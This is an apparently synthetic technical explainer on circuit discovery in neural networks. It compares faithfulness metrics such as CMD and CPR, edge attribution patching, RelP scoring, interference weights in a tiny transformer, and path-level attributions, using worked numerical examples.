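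They also explain why one example's score can get worse as its circuit grows. A small circuit may match the full model on that example by chance but work quite differently on others, just as three terms of the ten-input neuron happened to come close to the net sum. To guard against this, they use pessimistic unfaithfulness, which is the worst score at the chosen size or any larger one. For the example neuron, this raises the relative error at K = 3 from 14 to 57 per cent.

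The score also depends on how researchers average over examples. Suppose the full model's effects on two examples are 10 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 9 and 0.5. Dividing the total circuit effect by the total model effect gives 94 per cent. Averaging the separate percentages, 90 and 500, gives 295 per cent. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the totals, so that examples with tiny effects don't dominate. But dividing the totals can hide errors that offset each other. If the model's effects are 10 and 10 and the circuit's are 15 and 5, the score is a perfect 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

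A good faithfulness score on one kind of sentence may not carry over to another. Wu and colleagues took a circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". On the second sentence, the full model gave the correct verb forms 0.120 more probability than the wrong ones, and the sentence's own circuit gave them 0.072 more. The circuit from the first sentence gave the correct forms 0.224 less probability than the wrong ones.

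### Matching the measure to the question

For a single neuron, coverage and captured mass are easy to calculate and best reported together. The other measures become useful for questions about a whole dataset or the behaviour of a whole network.

| Question about the list | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How close is its sum to the net sum on this example? | Coverage or relative error | Can look good by coincidence |
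| How much of the gross sum does it include? | Captured mass | Can be high when the estimate is poor |
| Does it account for differences between examples? | Correlation | Unaffected by a constant error |
| How well does it predict the net sum across a dataset? | Explained variance, counting the average error | Depends on how much the net sum varies |
| Can these components produce the behaviour alone? | Normalised faithfulness | Depends on the ablation and can miss backups |
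| Can the rest of the network produce it without them? | Circuit completeness | Depends on the ablation |
| Does a ranking match the full network at many sizes? | CMD | Mostly reflects large circuits |
| Does a ranking find components that support the behaviour? | CPR | Rewards leaving out opposing components |

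## Should terms be ranked by size or by signed value?

The ten-input neuron's top two contributions are +5.0 and −4.0 when ranked by absolute value, and +5.0 and +2.0 when ranked by signed value. The net sum of all ten is 3.5, but the absolute-value pair sums to 1.0 and the signed pair to 7.0, twice the net sum. Adding terms to the signed list doesn't bring its sum closer to the net sum until it includes all ten. The sum peaks at 9.4 with all seven positive terms and is still 7.5 with nine terms, because the −4.0 comes last.

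The argument for ranking by absolute value is that an accurate account of the neuron has to include its large negative terms. In the example, the second-largest contribution is negative, so a signed ranking puts it last of the ten terms. Trained networks also contain strong negative contributions. GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), for example, includes "negative name movers", attention heads that lower the score of the correct name.

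Ranking by signed value suits the narrower question of which terms pushed the output up. Each negative term on a short list takes the place of a positive one, and negative terms don't help someone looking for the smallest set of components that can still do a task. The signed sum's overshoot is harmless as long as nobody reads that sum as an estimate of the net sum.

For a single neuron, absolute ranking is the better default. The positive terms on an absolute list are always the neuron's largest positive terms, so a reader can recover the start of the signed list from it. For example, the absolute list +5.0, −4.0, +2.0 and −1.5 contains the top two terms by signed value, +5.0 and +2.0. A short signed list gives no information about the negative terms.

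### Edge attribution patching

Absolute top-K selection of a circuit's edges goes back to edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. It is a shortcut for a slower method, activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, replaces what one edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, and records the change in a metric L, such as the logit difference. Each edge needs its own run. Edge attribution patching estimates the change for every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass:

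score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

Here e is the list of numbers on the edge, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If L is a neuron's pre-activation, the gradient is the weight and the score is wᵢ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ), which is the input's contribution with the corrupted prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed. Later work often subtracts in the opposite order, so that a positive score means support.

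Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each score, average over many pairs of prompts, and keep the k edges with the highest averages. An edge ranks high if corrupting it would change the metric a lot in either direction, so edges that lower the metric can rank as high as edges that raise it.

On two of three tasks for which other researchers had already identified circuits, these rankings matched the known circuit better than ACDC did. ACDC is an earlier method that tests edges by activation patching. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit scored beyond ±0.25.

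The scores were much less accurate as measurements. On a task of completing documentation for Python functions, they explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the activation-patching results and were typically too large by about a factor of two. One outlier was an edge that slightly opposed the behaviour, and its score exaggerated that effect. Ranking by absolute value would put such an edge near the top even though it has little effect.

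### Two rankings in one benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) ranks edges by signed score for CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, and by absolute score for CMD, the area between that curve and 1 (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*). In both cases, a greedy algorithm builds the circuit backwards from the output. It adds the top-ranked edges that feed components already in the circuit, then removes anything unconnected.

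Nikankin and colleagues observed that ranking edges by absolute score may select too many edges with negative scores, which makes the circuit less faithful. They took their scores from a version of edge attribution patching that uses Integrated Gradients, and changed only how they selected edges from those scores.

Their remedy reserves a share p of a circuit's k places for positive edges. It fills those places with the highest signed scores, and the rest with the remaining scores that are largest in absolute value. When p = 0, this is the same as absolute ranking. On the ten-input neuron, with k = 4 and p = 0.75, it keeps +5.0, +2.0, +0.8 and −4.0, which add up to 3.8. Absolute ranking gives 1.5 and signed ranking gives 8.4. The estimate of 3.8 is better than either of these, but the list includes +0.8 in place of the larger −1.5.

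They also tried keeping only edges with a stable sign. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1 per cent of edges in GPT-2 on IOI received both positive and negative scores. So did 6.5 per cent of edges in Qwen-2.5, a small language model from Alibaba, on multiple-choice questions. Both figures exclude edges with average scores very close to zero. To filter out unstable edges, Nikankin and colleagues used bootstrapping:

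1. From a dataset of N examples, draw ten sets of N examples each, allowing repeats.
2. Compute each edge's score on every set, then the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its ten scores.
3. Keep the edge only if the whole interval μ ± 1.96σ/√10 lies beyond a threshold on one side of zero.

The spread across bootstrap sets already measures the uncertainty of an edge's score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow and the filter looser than it looks.

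Finally, they replaced the greedy algorithm with integer programming, which looks for the valid circuit with the highest total score. A valid circuit has at most k edges and includes the model's input and output. Each of its other nodes must have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge.

The table shows the CMD on the validation data for each change made on its own; a lower CMD is better. The multiple-choice questions ask about the colour of an object just described in the prompt, and ARC-Easy contains grade-school science questions.

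| Model and task | Absolute ranking, greedy | Reserved share | Stable edges only | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.0411 | 0.0221 | 0.0965 | 0.0370 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0254 | 0.0217 | 0.2849 | 0.0242 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0564 | 0.0606 | 0.0350 | 0.0646 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1403 | 0.1484 | 0.3260 | 0.1348 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.1234 | 0.1058 | 0.0906 | 0.1253 |
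| Gemma-2, ARC-Easy | 0.0417 | 0.0548 | 0.0489 | 0.0477 |

Reserving places for positive edges nearly halved the CMD for GPT-2 on IOI but raised it by almost a third for Gemma-2 on ARC-Easy. It helped in three settings and hurt in three, even though Nikankin and colleagues chose the share of reserved places separately for each model and task. They tried only shares from 0.3 to 0.9, so they couldn't choose plain absolute ranking where it worked best.

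Keeping only stable edges raised CPR in all six settings, for example from 2.26 to 2.62 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, but for that same model and task it made CMD eleven times worse. An edge with an unstable sign doesn't reliably support the behaviour. It may still have large effects on individual examples, so a circuit without it may no longer behave like the full model.

### Small gains on the test data

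On the test data, Nikankin and colleagues combined integer programming with the reserved share for CMD, and with the stability filter for CPR. Each combination beat the baseline in four of six settings. The four gains in CMD were between 0.0004 and 0.0026. For Gemma-2 on IOI, CMD worsened from 0.0658 to 0.0760, a larger change than the four gains combined. The baseline's CMD for GPT-2 on IOI also differed by 0.0103 between the validation and test data, so gains this small could easily be chance.

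These results provide even less evidence about the reserved share. In the four settings where the combination won, its validation score was the same as that of integer programming alone, so the reserved share probably hadn't changed the circuits. In the two settings where the reserved share did change the validation score, the combination lost to the baseline on the test data.

Arad and colleagues report that, on a private test set, a version with all three changes had a higher CPR than the usual selection with the same kind of edge scores in seven of nine settings. CMD was nearly the same in eight settings, but rose from 0.14 to 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on the multiple-choice questions. That test set has only 50 examples, but the increase is much larger than any of the gains. A selection rule that works on three small models may therefore fail badly on a larger one.

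### Why a higher total score may not help

Nikankin and colleagues found that integer programming produced circuits with clearly higher total scores than the greedy algorithm did, but that these circuits weren't much more faithful. They suspect the scores don't reflect the true importance of the edges, and that better scores might make integer programming more useful.

Better scores would probably help, but they wouldn't solve the problem for CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model. Neither the signed total nor the absolute total measures that. Even for a single neuron, whose contributions are exact, choosing terms for the highest signed total can overshoot the neuron's full sum, and choosing them for the highest absolute total only maximises captured mass.

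In a whole network, scores also don't add up in the way that integer programming assumes. Each score estimates the effect of changing one edge while the rest of the network stays intact, whereas a circuit test changes almost everything outside the circuit at once. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, where a model takes a weighted average of values from different positions. If the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, the output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions leaves the output at 1, because the other position takes over its weight, but removing both changes the output to 0. The individual effects of these two positions therefore sum to zero, even though together they account for the whole output.

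Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, averaging between 65 and 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. A top-K list based on separate effects could leave out both positions, and the omission would not show up in the total of the dropped scores. That total can also be too high, because two edges on the same path can both be credited with the same effect.

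It is therefore safer to use edge scores for ranking and to measure the circuit's effect directly. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) did this for individual weights in transformers they trained to predict steps in formal proofs. They ranked the weights by absolute score but didn't assume that the scores add up to the total effect. To check the ranking, they ablated the top weights and compared the rise in the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) with the average rise from ablating matched random weights. Ablating the top weights caused a larger rise in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model.

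This supports the ranking without requiring the scores to be additive. But ranking by absolute value mixes weights that reduce the loss with weights that increase it, and ablating them together shows only their net effect. In the other two cases, the top weights might not have mattered much, or their effects might have cancelled. Ablating the two kinds of weights separately would distinguish these explanations.

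### Does CMD penalise correct answers?

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes how gradients pass through the network to account for self-repair and other interactions. On MIB, GIM had a higher CPR than the Integrated Gradients version of edge attribution patching in all eleven combinations of model and task, averaging 2.13 against 1.56. But both methods had an average CMD of 0.07. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at distinguishing positive from negative components, which CMD doesn't measure because it uses absolute scores.

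They also argue that CMD is flawed because it penalizes a method for correctly giving a negative component a large score. The method will include that component early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and raises its CMD.

This can happen, but it depends on how the contributions are distributed. Suppose one method scores all the contributions of the ten-input neuron correctly, and another makes a single mistake by scoring the −4.0 as zero, which ranks it last. The correct method has a CMD of 0.31 and the mistaken one 0.86, because without the −4.0 the sum stays far too high until the final term.

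A neuron with one contribution of −4.0 and fifteen of +0.5 has the same net sum of 3.5. The correct absolute ranking starts with −4.0, and its running sum doesn't get back to zero until the ninth term. Its CMD is 1.10, while a method that misses the −4.0 scores 0.54. The objection is therefore right when a few large terms oppose the output and many small ones support it. In the ten-input neuron, where one supporting term is larger than any opposing term, the correct method gets the better CMD.

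The mixed results for the reserved share suggest that both situations may occur in trained networks. Even where the objection holds, CMD is accurate about the circuit, since a circuit with the main opposing component and only a few supporting ones does behave differently from the full model. The mistake is to treat CMD as a test of whether a method has identified the important components.

CPR has the opposite bias, since a circuit scores higher when it leaves opponents out. GIM's high CPR is therefore good evidence that it ranks supporters first, but weaker evidence for Edin and colleagues' claim that its circuits are more faithful. One can check more directly whether a method has found real opponents by ablating the components with large negative scores and seeing whether the behaviour gets stronger.

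## How many terms are enough in trained networks?

The answer depends on the units in which we write the sum. In a language model, most neurons belong to MLP layers, which process each token separately. An MLP layer first computes its neurons' activations, hⱼ, and then mixes them through a second set of weights, Wₖⱼ, to produce its outputs, mₖ. If gₖ is the gradient of the quantity we want to explain with respect to output k, we can write the layer's contribution in two ways:

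Σₖ gₖmₖ = Σⱼ hⱼ(Σₖ gₖWₖⱼ)

The left side has one term per output and the right side has one per neuron. Both have the same total, but one list may be much shorter than the other. Suppose only one neuron is active, it adds 1 to each of four outputs, and every gradient is 1. The left side then has four terms of +1, and the right side has a single term of +4. A one-term list therefore has 25 per cent coverage on the left and 100 per cent on the right.

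### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues measured how much the units matter on a standard test of grammar. The model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb after four kinds of sentence opening:

- a plain subject ("The parents")
- a subject followed by a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars")
- a subject inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers")
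- a subject followed by a whole relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like")

Each opening has a partner whose subject differs in number. For each kind, the team scored every unit on 300 such pairs, kept the k units with the highest average scores, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. They measured behaviour as the logit difference between the two verb forms, and ablated all units outside the circuit by setting them to their averages.

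When Arora and colleagues used Integrated Gradients for the scores, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. MLP activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs in two Gemma-2 models.

The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token position. For example, one neuron in layer 19 appears three times in a circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so a six-token sentence, including the start marker, has about 2.75 million possible entries. A circuit of 200 contains less than 0.01 per cent of them.

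However, the test ablated only the MLP neurons and left the attention layers working normally. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to restore what the MLP layers add to the choice of verb, but they can't produce the behaviour without the rest of the model.

The scores also have no obvious cutoff. Arora and colleagues list the top neurons in a 500-neuron circuit for the sentences with a prepositional phrase. At the last token, the largest score is 0.516, the tenth is 0.197 and the twentieth is 0.104. A list of five or ten neurons would be easier to read but would leave out many others of similar importance.

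### Why the units make such a difference

Arora and colleagues suggest that MLP activations work better because they form a privileged basis, meaning that the network's design gives each activation a special role. The layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so training can make one neuron respond to plural nouns and another to something else. The layer doesn't apply a nonlinearity to its outputs, so we could replace them with mixtures of themselves and adjust the later weights so that the model computes the same thing. There is therefore little reason for any one output to have a meaning of its own.

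The measured scores fit this explanation. MLP activations had a wider spread of scores and more extreme values than the other units, so fewer of them were needed to add up to a given effect. The top-scoring activations also came from layers throughout the model, while the top-scoring MLP outputs came mostly from the last two layers.

Many researchers had concluded that neurons were poor units for circuits and used features from sparse autoencoders instead. These autoencoders are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found that about 100 such features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons of this kind had used MLP outputs as the neurons. With MLP activations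 and RelP, neuron circuits in Llama were about as small as feature circuits.

A small circuit doesn't show that its units are good, though. For any one neuron, we can always find a mixture of inputs that contributes the whole net sum, as in the rotation example for WINA. A short list is informative only if its units have a meaning we can check without using the sum. Some of the neurons here have such a meaning, including one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages and that the circuit includes at the subject.

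### How RelP makes the scores add up

Jafari et al. and Arora et al. developed RelP at the same time. It makes the scores add up by treating certain quantities as constants when computing the gradient.

For example, Llama's activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. When x is 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true gradient is 1.09, so input times gradient gives 2.18, which is too high. RelP freezes σ(x) at 0.88 and gets 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, the correct total. It also freezes the attention weights and the normalising factor.

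This still leaves one multiplication in each MLP layer, because a Llama neuron's activation is the product of two sums. If the sums are 3 and 2, the activation is 6. The gradient is 2 for the first sum and 3 for the second, so input times gradient gives each sum a score of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both scores so that they add up to the activation. Without the halving, the total would double every time a path went through an MLP layer.

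The total of RelP's scores is exact when the baseline is zero. With a matched sentence as the baseline, RelP multiplies the change in each activation by a gradient whose frozen values all come from the original sentence, so the scores may not add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two sentences.

Jafari and colleagues checked individual scores by comparing them with activation patching results. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the IOI task, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers. RelP's average CMD was 0.08, the same as for edge attribution patching with ordinary gradients. The choice of method may therefore matter less for large components.

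### How far the result generalises

The held-out pairs follow the same templates as the training pairs, so the test shows that the circuit works for new words in the same kind of sentence. Agreement is also an unusually narrow task, because the two sentences in a pair differ in one word and anything that affects both verb forms equally cancels out of the logit difference.

Addition seems to need more neurons than agreement. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that keeping about 1 per cent of neurons, or 4,587, and setting the rest to their averages gave correct answers on 80 per cent of prompts. That is over twenty times as many neurons as for agreement, although the two studies measured success differently. The choice of measure had a large effect even within the addition study, where ablating some neurons improved the logit difference but lowered accuracy.

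Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether the same neurons matter from one example to the next. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the top 10 per cent of units, then looked for shared units, meaning those in at least half of the task's lists. The table shows the share of a typical example's list made up of shared units. It also shows the specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own shared units than when they ablated another task's.

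| Units | Scoring method | Share of list (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | Integrated Gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Integrated Gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The few neurons that recur are therefore important for their own task, but they make up only about 4 per cent of the list for any one example. The share may be this small partly because the lists are so long. The top 10 per cent is between 23,000 and 35,000 neurons, many of which probably have tiny scores and get onto the list by chance. But even in the shortest lists, which kept the top 1 per cent, neurons recurred much less than larger components.

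The two scoring methods also chose mostly different neurons. Of all the neurons in either method's circuit for a task, only 16 per cent were in both. Arora and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a small circuit for agreement exists, but weaker evidence that those 200 neurons are the only ones that would work. Replacing neurons with learned features may not solve this problem. Li and Subramani found that, in Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent across examples than circuits of neurons.

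### Rewriting a small model as direct weights

Attribution scores explain one input at a time, or an average over similar inputs. A more ambitious aim is to read from the weights which connections matter on any input. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this is difficult because some large weights may be accidental by-products of how the network stores information. They say that avoiding these interference weights was their main reason for studying single examples.

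In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. All parts of the model pass information through a shared list of 256 numbers. The researchers multiplied the matrices that write to this list by those that read from it to get one "virtual" weight for each pair of endpoints. The endpoints are 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 possible next tokens and 4,096 features from a transcoder that imitates the MLP layer.

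This rewriting turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. For example, there are 5,120 × 4,096, or about 21 million, direct weights from tokens and positions to next tokens. But these connections all pass through the same 256 numbers, so the model can't set each weight independently. If training strengthens one useful connection, it may also strengthen useless ones.

To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict a final "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to each possible next token's logit. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly highly. If we kept only each path's top-scoring token, we would miss "E".

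### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predicted probabilities. For a weight into a next token's logit, it is

effectiveness = ½ × average of c²p(1 − p),

where c is the weight's contribution on a given token of text and p is the probability that the model gives to that next token. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the model is already almost certain either way. A contribution to a next token with a probability of 0.5 counts 2,500 times as much as an equal contribution to one with a probability of 0.0001.

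Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, the rise on one token of text is

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ)), plus c if this next token is the correct one.

A weight's score is positive if the weight is helpful and negative if it is harmful, because removing a harmful weight lowers the loss. The largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the extra c never applies. Since c is positive, the logarithm is always negative, and the weight is harmful whenever it has any effect.

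It is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", though, because other contributions keep the probability of "utions" low. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Size was sometimes informative, since the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text favoured Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a better guide at the very top, as nearly all the weights ranked highest by effectiveness were helpful, but those further down were a mix of helpful and harmful. Effectiveness measures only how much a weight does, not whether that effect is good.

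### How much can be removed

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for assigning every token equal probability. The last column shows the added loss divided by this 4.94-nat improvement.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Added loss (nats) | Share of the improvement lost |
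|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 | 0.003% |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.0107 | 0.2% |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.0702 | 1.4% |

Removing the smallest weights instead caused much more damage at every level. But even in the last row, there are still 17 times as many weights as the original model had parameters. Keeping only 1 per cent, which would bring the count back to about the original size, seriously damaged the predictions.

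The team also measured helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights, and 47.6 per cent had positive scores. About 2.4 per cent of all weights would account for 90 per cent of the total positive helpfulness, but that is still 8 million weights. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because each score comes from removing one weight while keeping all the others.

Turner and colleagues attribute this model's lack of sparsity to the units and suspect that no better ranking would fix it. The same computation might need far fewer weights if the units were, for example, groups of tokens such as languages or parts of speech. But the model was trained only briefly, and its loss was still falling at the end, so more training might change how many weights it needs.

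Another approach is to train a model from the start to have mostly zero weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this makes circuits much easier to understand but the model less capable. Keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

### Weight, product or effect?

These studies use three different rankings. The invented example below has three connections, each into a different next token, and each ranking puts a different connection first.

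| Connection | Weight | Input | Weight × input | Probability of the next token | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **5.0** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.026 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.0 | **3.0** | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | **0.12** |

Ranking by weight needs no data, but it includes connections whose inputs are rarely active. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses weights only to find candidates. To describe what activates a transcoder feature, it selects tokens whose weights are extreme outliers, then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

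For one neuron on one input, ranking contributions by weight times input is usually enough. The contributions all go into the same sum, and a small change to that sum has the same effect on the output whichever input it came from, so ranking by effect would give the same order. The two rankings differ when we compare connections into different neurons, as in the table, or when we average over many inputs and the neuron matters more on some than on others.

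But neither ranking by weight nor ranking by product accounts for large terms that cancel. Turner and colleagues found a clear case in a feature that responds to new lines in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights came from token positions, but position also reached the feature through attention. As one input rose, the other fell by almost the same amount (the slope was −0.993). Their sum was nearly constant and never exceeded about 30 per cent of what the feature needed to activate, so the direct weights alone give the misleading impression that the feature responds to where a token is in the text.

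Multiplying each weight by its input wouldn't have helped, because a position's input is 1 whenever the token is there, so its contribution equals its weight. A list of the largest direct terms would have included the position and left out the attention input that offsets it. Summing everything that comes from position before ranking would have avoided the mistake.

The most effective weights into the feature came from the newline token and other whitespace tokens, which inhibit it. This gave a better explanation, in which attention detects that the text is code and the inhibition stops the feature from activating on whitespace other than new lines. The position weights probably score low partly because each position occurs only once in a text of 1,024 tokens, so averaging almost eliminates its effect. Removing one of them could still have a large effect on a single example.

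### What about a single neuron?

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how closely the K largest contributions reproduce the pre-activation of individual neurons in a language model. The addition study comes closest. About 700 of its 4,587 top neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the combined direct effect of all 4,587 on the output, but that sum is over contributions to the model's output, not over one neuron's inputs. The effective paths in image classifiers come from single-neuron sums, but their published densities don't include the remainder.

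WINA's results suggest that the number of terms needed in general is much larger than 200. WINA kept about a third of the inputs to each layer, which is over a thousand terms per neuron, and Llama-2-7B still lost several points of accuracy. Arora and colleagues could use far fewer units because they needed to preserve only one grammatical choice.

Anyone measuring this would also have to choose which terms to count. A neuron in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B directly receives 4,096 numbers, but these are entries in the list that all layers share, so they have the same problem as MLP outputs. The neuron's largest weight-input products may be easy to calculate but hard to interpret. We could instead trace the sum back to the neurons in layers 0 to 19, treating the normalising factor as a constant. That would give 286,720 terms at the same token position, 70 times as many, plus those from attention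 and the token itself, but the largest terms might explain more.

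## What happens when the cut is repeated layer by layer?

The terms in a neuron's top-K list usually come from other neurons, each with its own attribution sum. To trace an output back to the input, a researcher can keep the K largest terms of the output neuron, then the K largest terms of each neuron on that list, and so on back to the pixels or words. This produces a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edges are the kept contributions. The effective path is one such graph. With K = 10, the graph has up to 10 neurons one layer back, 100 two layers back and 1,000 three layers back, though usually fewer because the lists overlap.

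### When every term is positive

Suppose all contributions are positive, there are no biases, and every list covers 90 per cent of its neuron's net sum. The output neuron's list then accounts for 90 per cent of the output. Each neuron on that list has its own list, which accounts for 90 per cent of that neuron, so two layers back the graph explains 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the output. Ten layers back it explains 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent.

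A reader who checked only one list would see 90 per cent coverage and might not suspect this loss. To explain 90 per cent of the output after ten layers, each list would have to cover 98.95 per cent of its sum. For the neuron with contributions of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, that means keeping about 925 terms instead of about 470.

### Cancellation and thresholds

When contributions have both signs, the loss depends on which terms the lists omit. Suppose an output of 1 comes from one neuron contributing +10 and another contributing −9. If the earlier lists cover 90 per cent of each neuron, the graph accounts for 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 of the output. If they cover 85 per cent of the first and 95 per cent of the second, it accounts for 8.5 − 8.55 = −0.05, which has the wrong sign.

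We can still limit the error. Let m be the captured mass of every list, κ the cancellation ratio of every neuron, and δ the largest relative error that the kept terms already have from earlier cuts. Ignoring biases, the relative error after the next cut is at most

κ(mδ + 1 − m).

Suppose each list captures 99 per cent of the gross sum. After ten cuts, the upper limit on the error is 10 per cent if nothing cancels, but about 1,900 per cent if κ is 2. Errors usually offset one another to some extent, so the actual error should be far below 1,900 per cent, but we can't tell how far without measuring it.

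Nonlinearities make the error even harder to predict. For example, a ReLU neuron with a net sum of 10 and a bias of −9.5 outputs 0.5. If the kept terms add up to 9, the pre-activation falls to −0.5 and the output to zero, so a 10 per cent shortfall in the sum removes the whole output. In a neuron far below its threshold, the same shortfall would leave the output at zero.

### Scoring whole paths

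Another approach is to score complete paths from input to output and make only one cut. In a linear network, a path's contribution is the input times every weight along the path. For example, an input of 2 that passes through weights of 3, −1 and 0.5 contributes −3. Complete Path Contribution, the method of Liu and colleagues, extends this to nonlinear networks by using derivatives in place of weights:

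C = (x₀ − x₀′) × ∫ J₁(α) J₂(α) … J_L(α) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1.

Here x₀ is the input where the path starts and x₀′ is its baseline. Each J is the rate at which one neuron on the path responds to the neuron before it. The integral averages the product of these rates as the whole input moves in a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to its actual value (α = 1).

By the chain rule, the products for all paths from one input add up to the gradient for that input. Path contributions therefore divide each input's Integrated Gradients score among its paths to the output, and they add up to the total change in the output. An earlier method called influence paths used the same quantity. Liu and colleagues add a proof that conservation holds at every level, meaning that the contributions of a layer's neurons, of the edges between two layers and of all the paths have the same total. This holds because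 each path in a layered network passes through exactly one neuron in each layer, so grouping the paths by neuron counts every path once.

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, which leaves a small error. When Liu and colleagues increased the steps from 128 to 512 for an image-classifying transformer, the error for one class fell from 1.8 to 0.2 per cent of the change in output.

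One of their examples computes a + b − ab from inputs a and b, using a hidden neuron for the product ab. With a = 1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero, the output is 1. The table compares each path's contribution with the effect of removing only that path and with its effect when it is the only path present.

| Path | Contribution | Removed alone | Present alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, directly | +1 | +1 | +1 |
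| a, through the product | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b, through the product | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b, directly | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Only the contributions add up to the actual output. The product needs both inputs, so removing either of its paths eliminates the whole −2, while the contributions split the −2 equally between the two paths. The example also shows why paths can be more informative than neurons. Input a has a net contribution of zero because the +1 from its direct path cancels the −1 from its path through the product.

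### How much a few paths cover

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They measured how many of the top neurons, edges or paths account for half of the output change. The last column shows their reported shares converted to approximate counts.

| Units | Total | Share needed | Approximate number |
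|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one layer | 128 | close to 10% | 13 |
| Edges between two hidden layers | 16,384 | about 1% | 160 |
| Paths | 1.6 billion | under 0.1% | up to 1.6 million |

They conclude that the computation is much sparser at the level of paths. That is true of the shares, but a million paths are too many for a person to read, while 13 neurons are not. The appendix with these results doesn't state whether "top" means largest by signed or absolute value. If the ranking is signed, the sum over a longer list could overshoot the output, as it can for the effective path.

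Paths also cancel more than edges do. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, Liu and colleagues compared its 128 outgoing edges with the 16,384 paths that continue through the next two layers. They did this for all 100 combinations of a digit class and an output score. The cancellation ratio was about three times as large for paths. Some increase was expected, because splitting an edge into paths can raise the gross sum but can't lower it, while the net sum stays the same. This doesn't predict the size of the increase, which was nearly the same in three networks trained from different random starting points. To guarantee the same accuracy, a list of paths can therefore omit only about a third of the share of the gross sum that a list of edges can.

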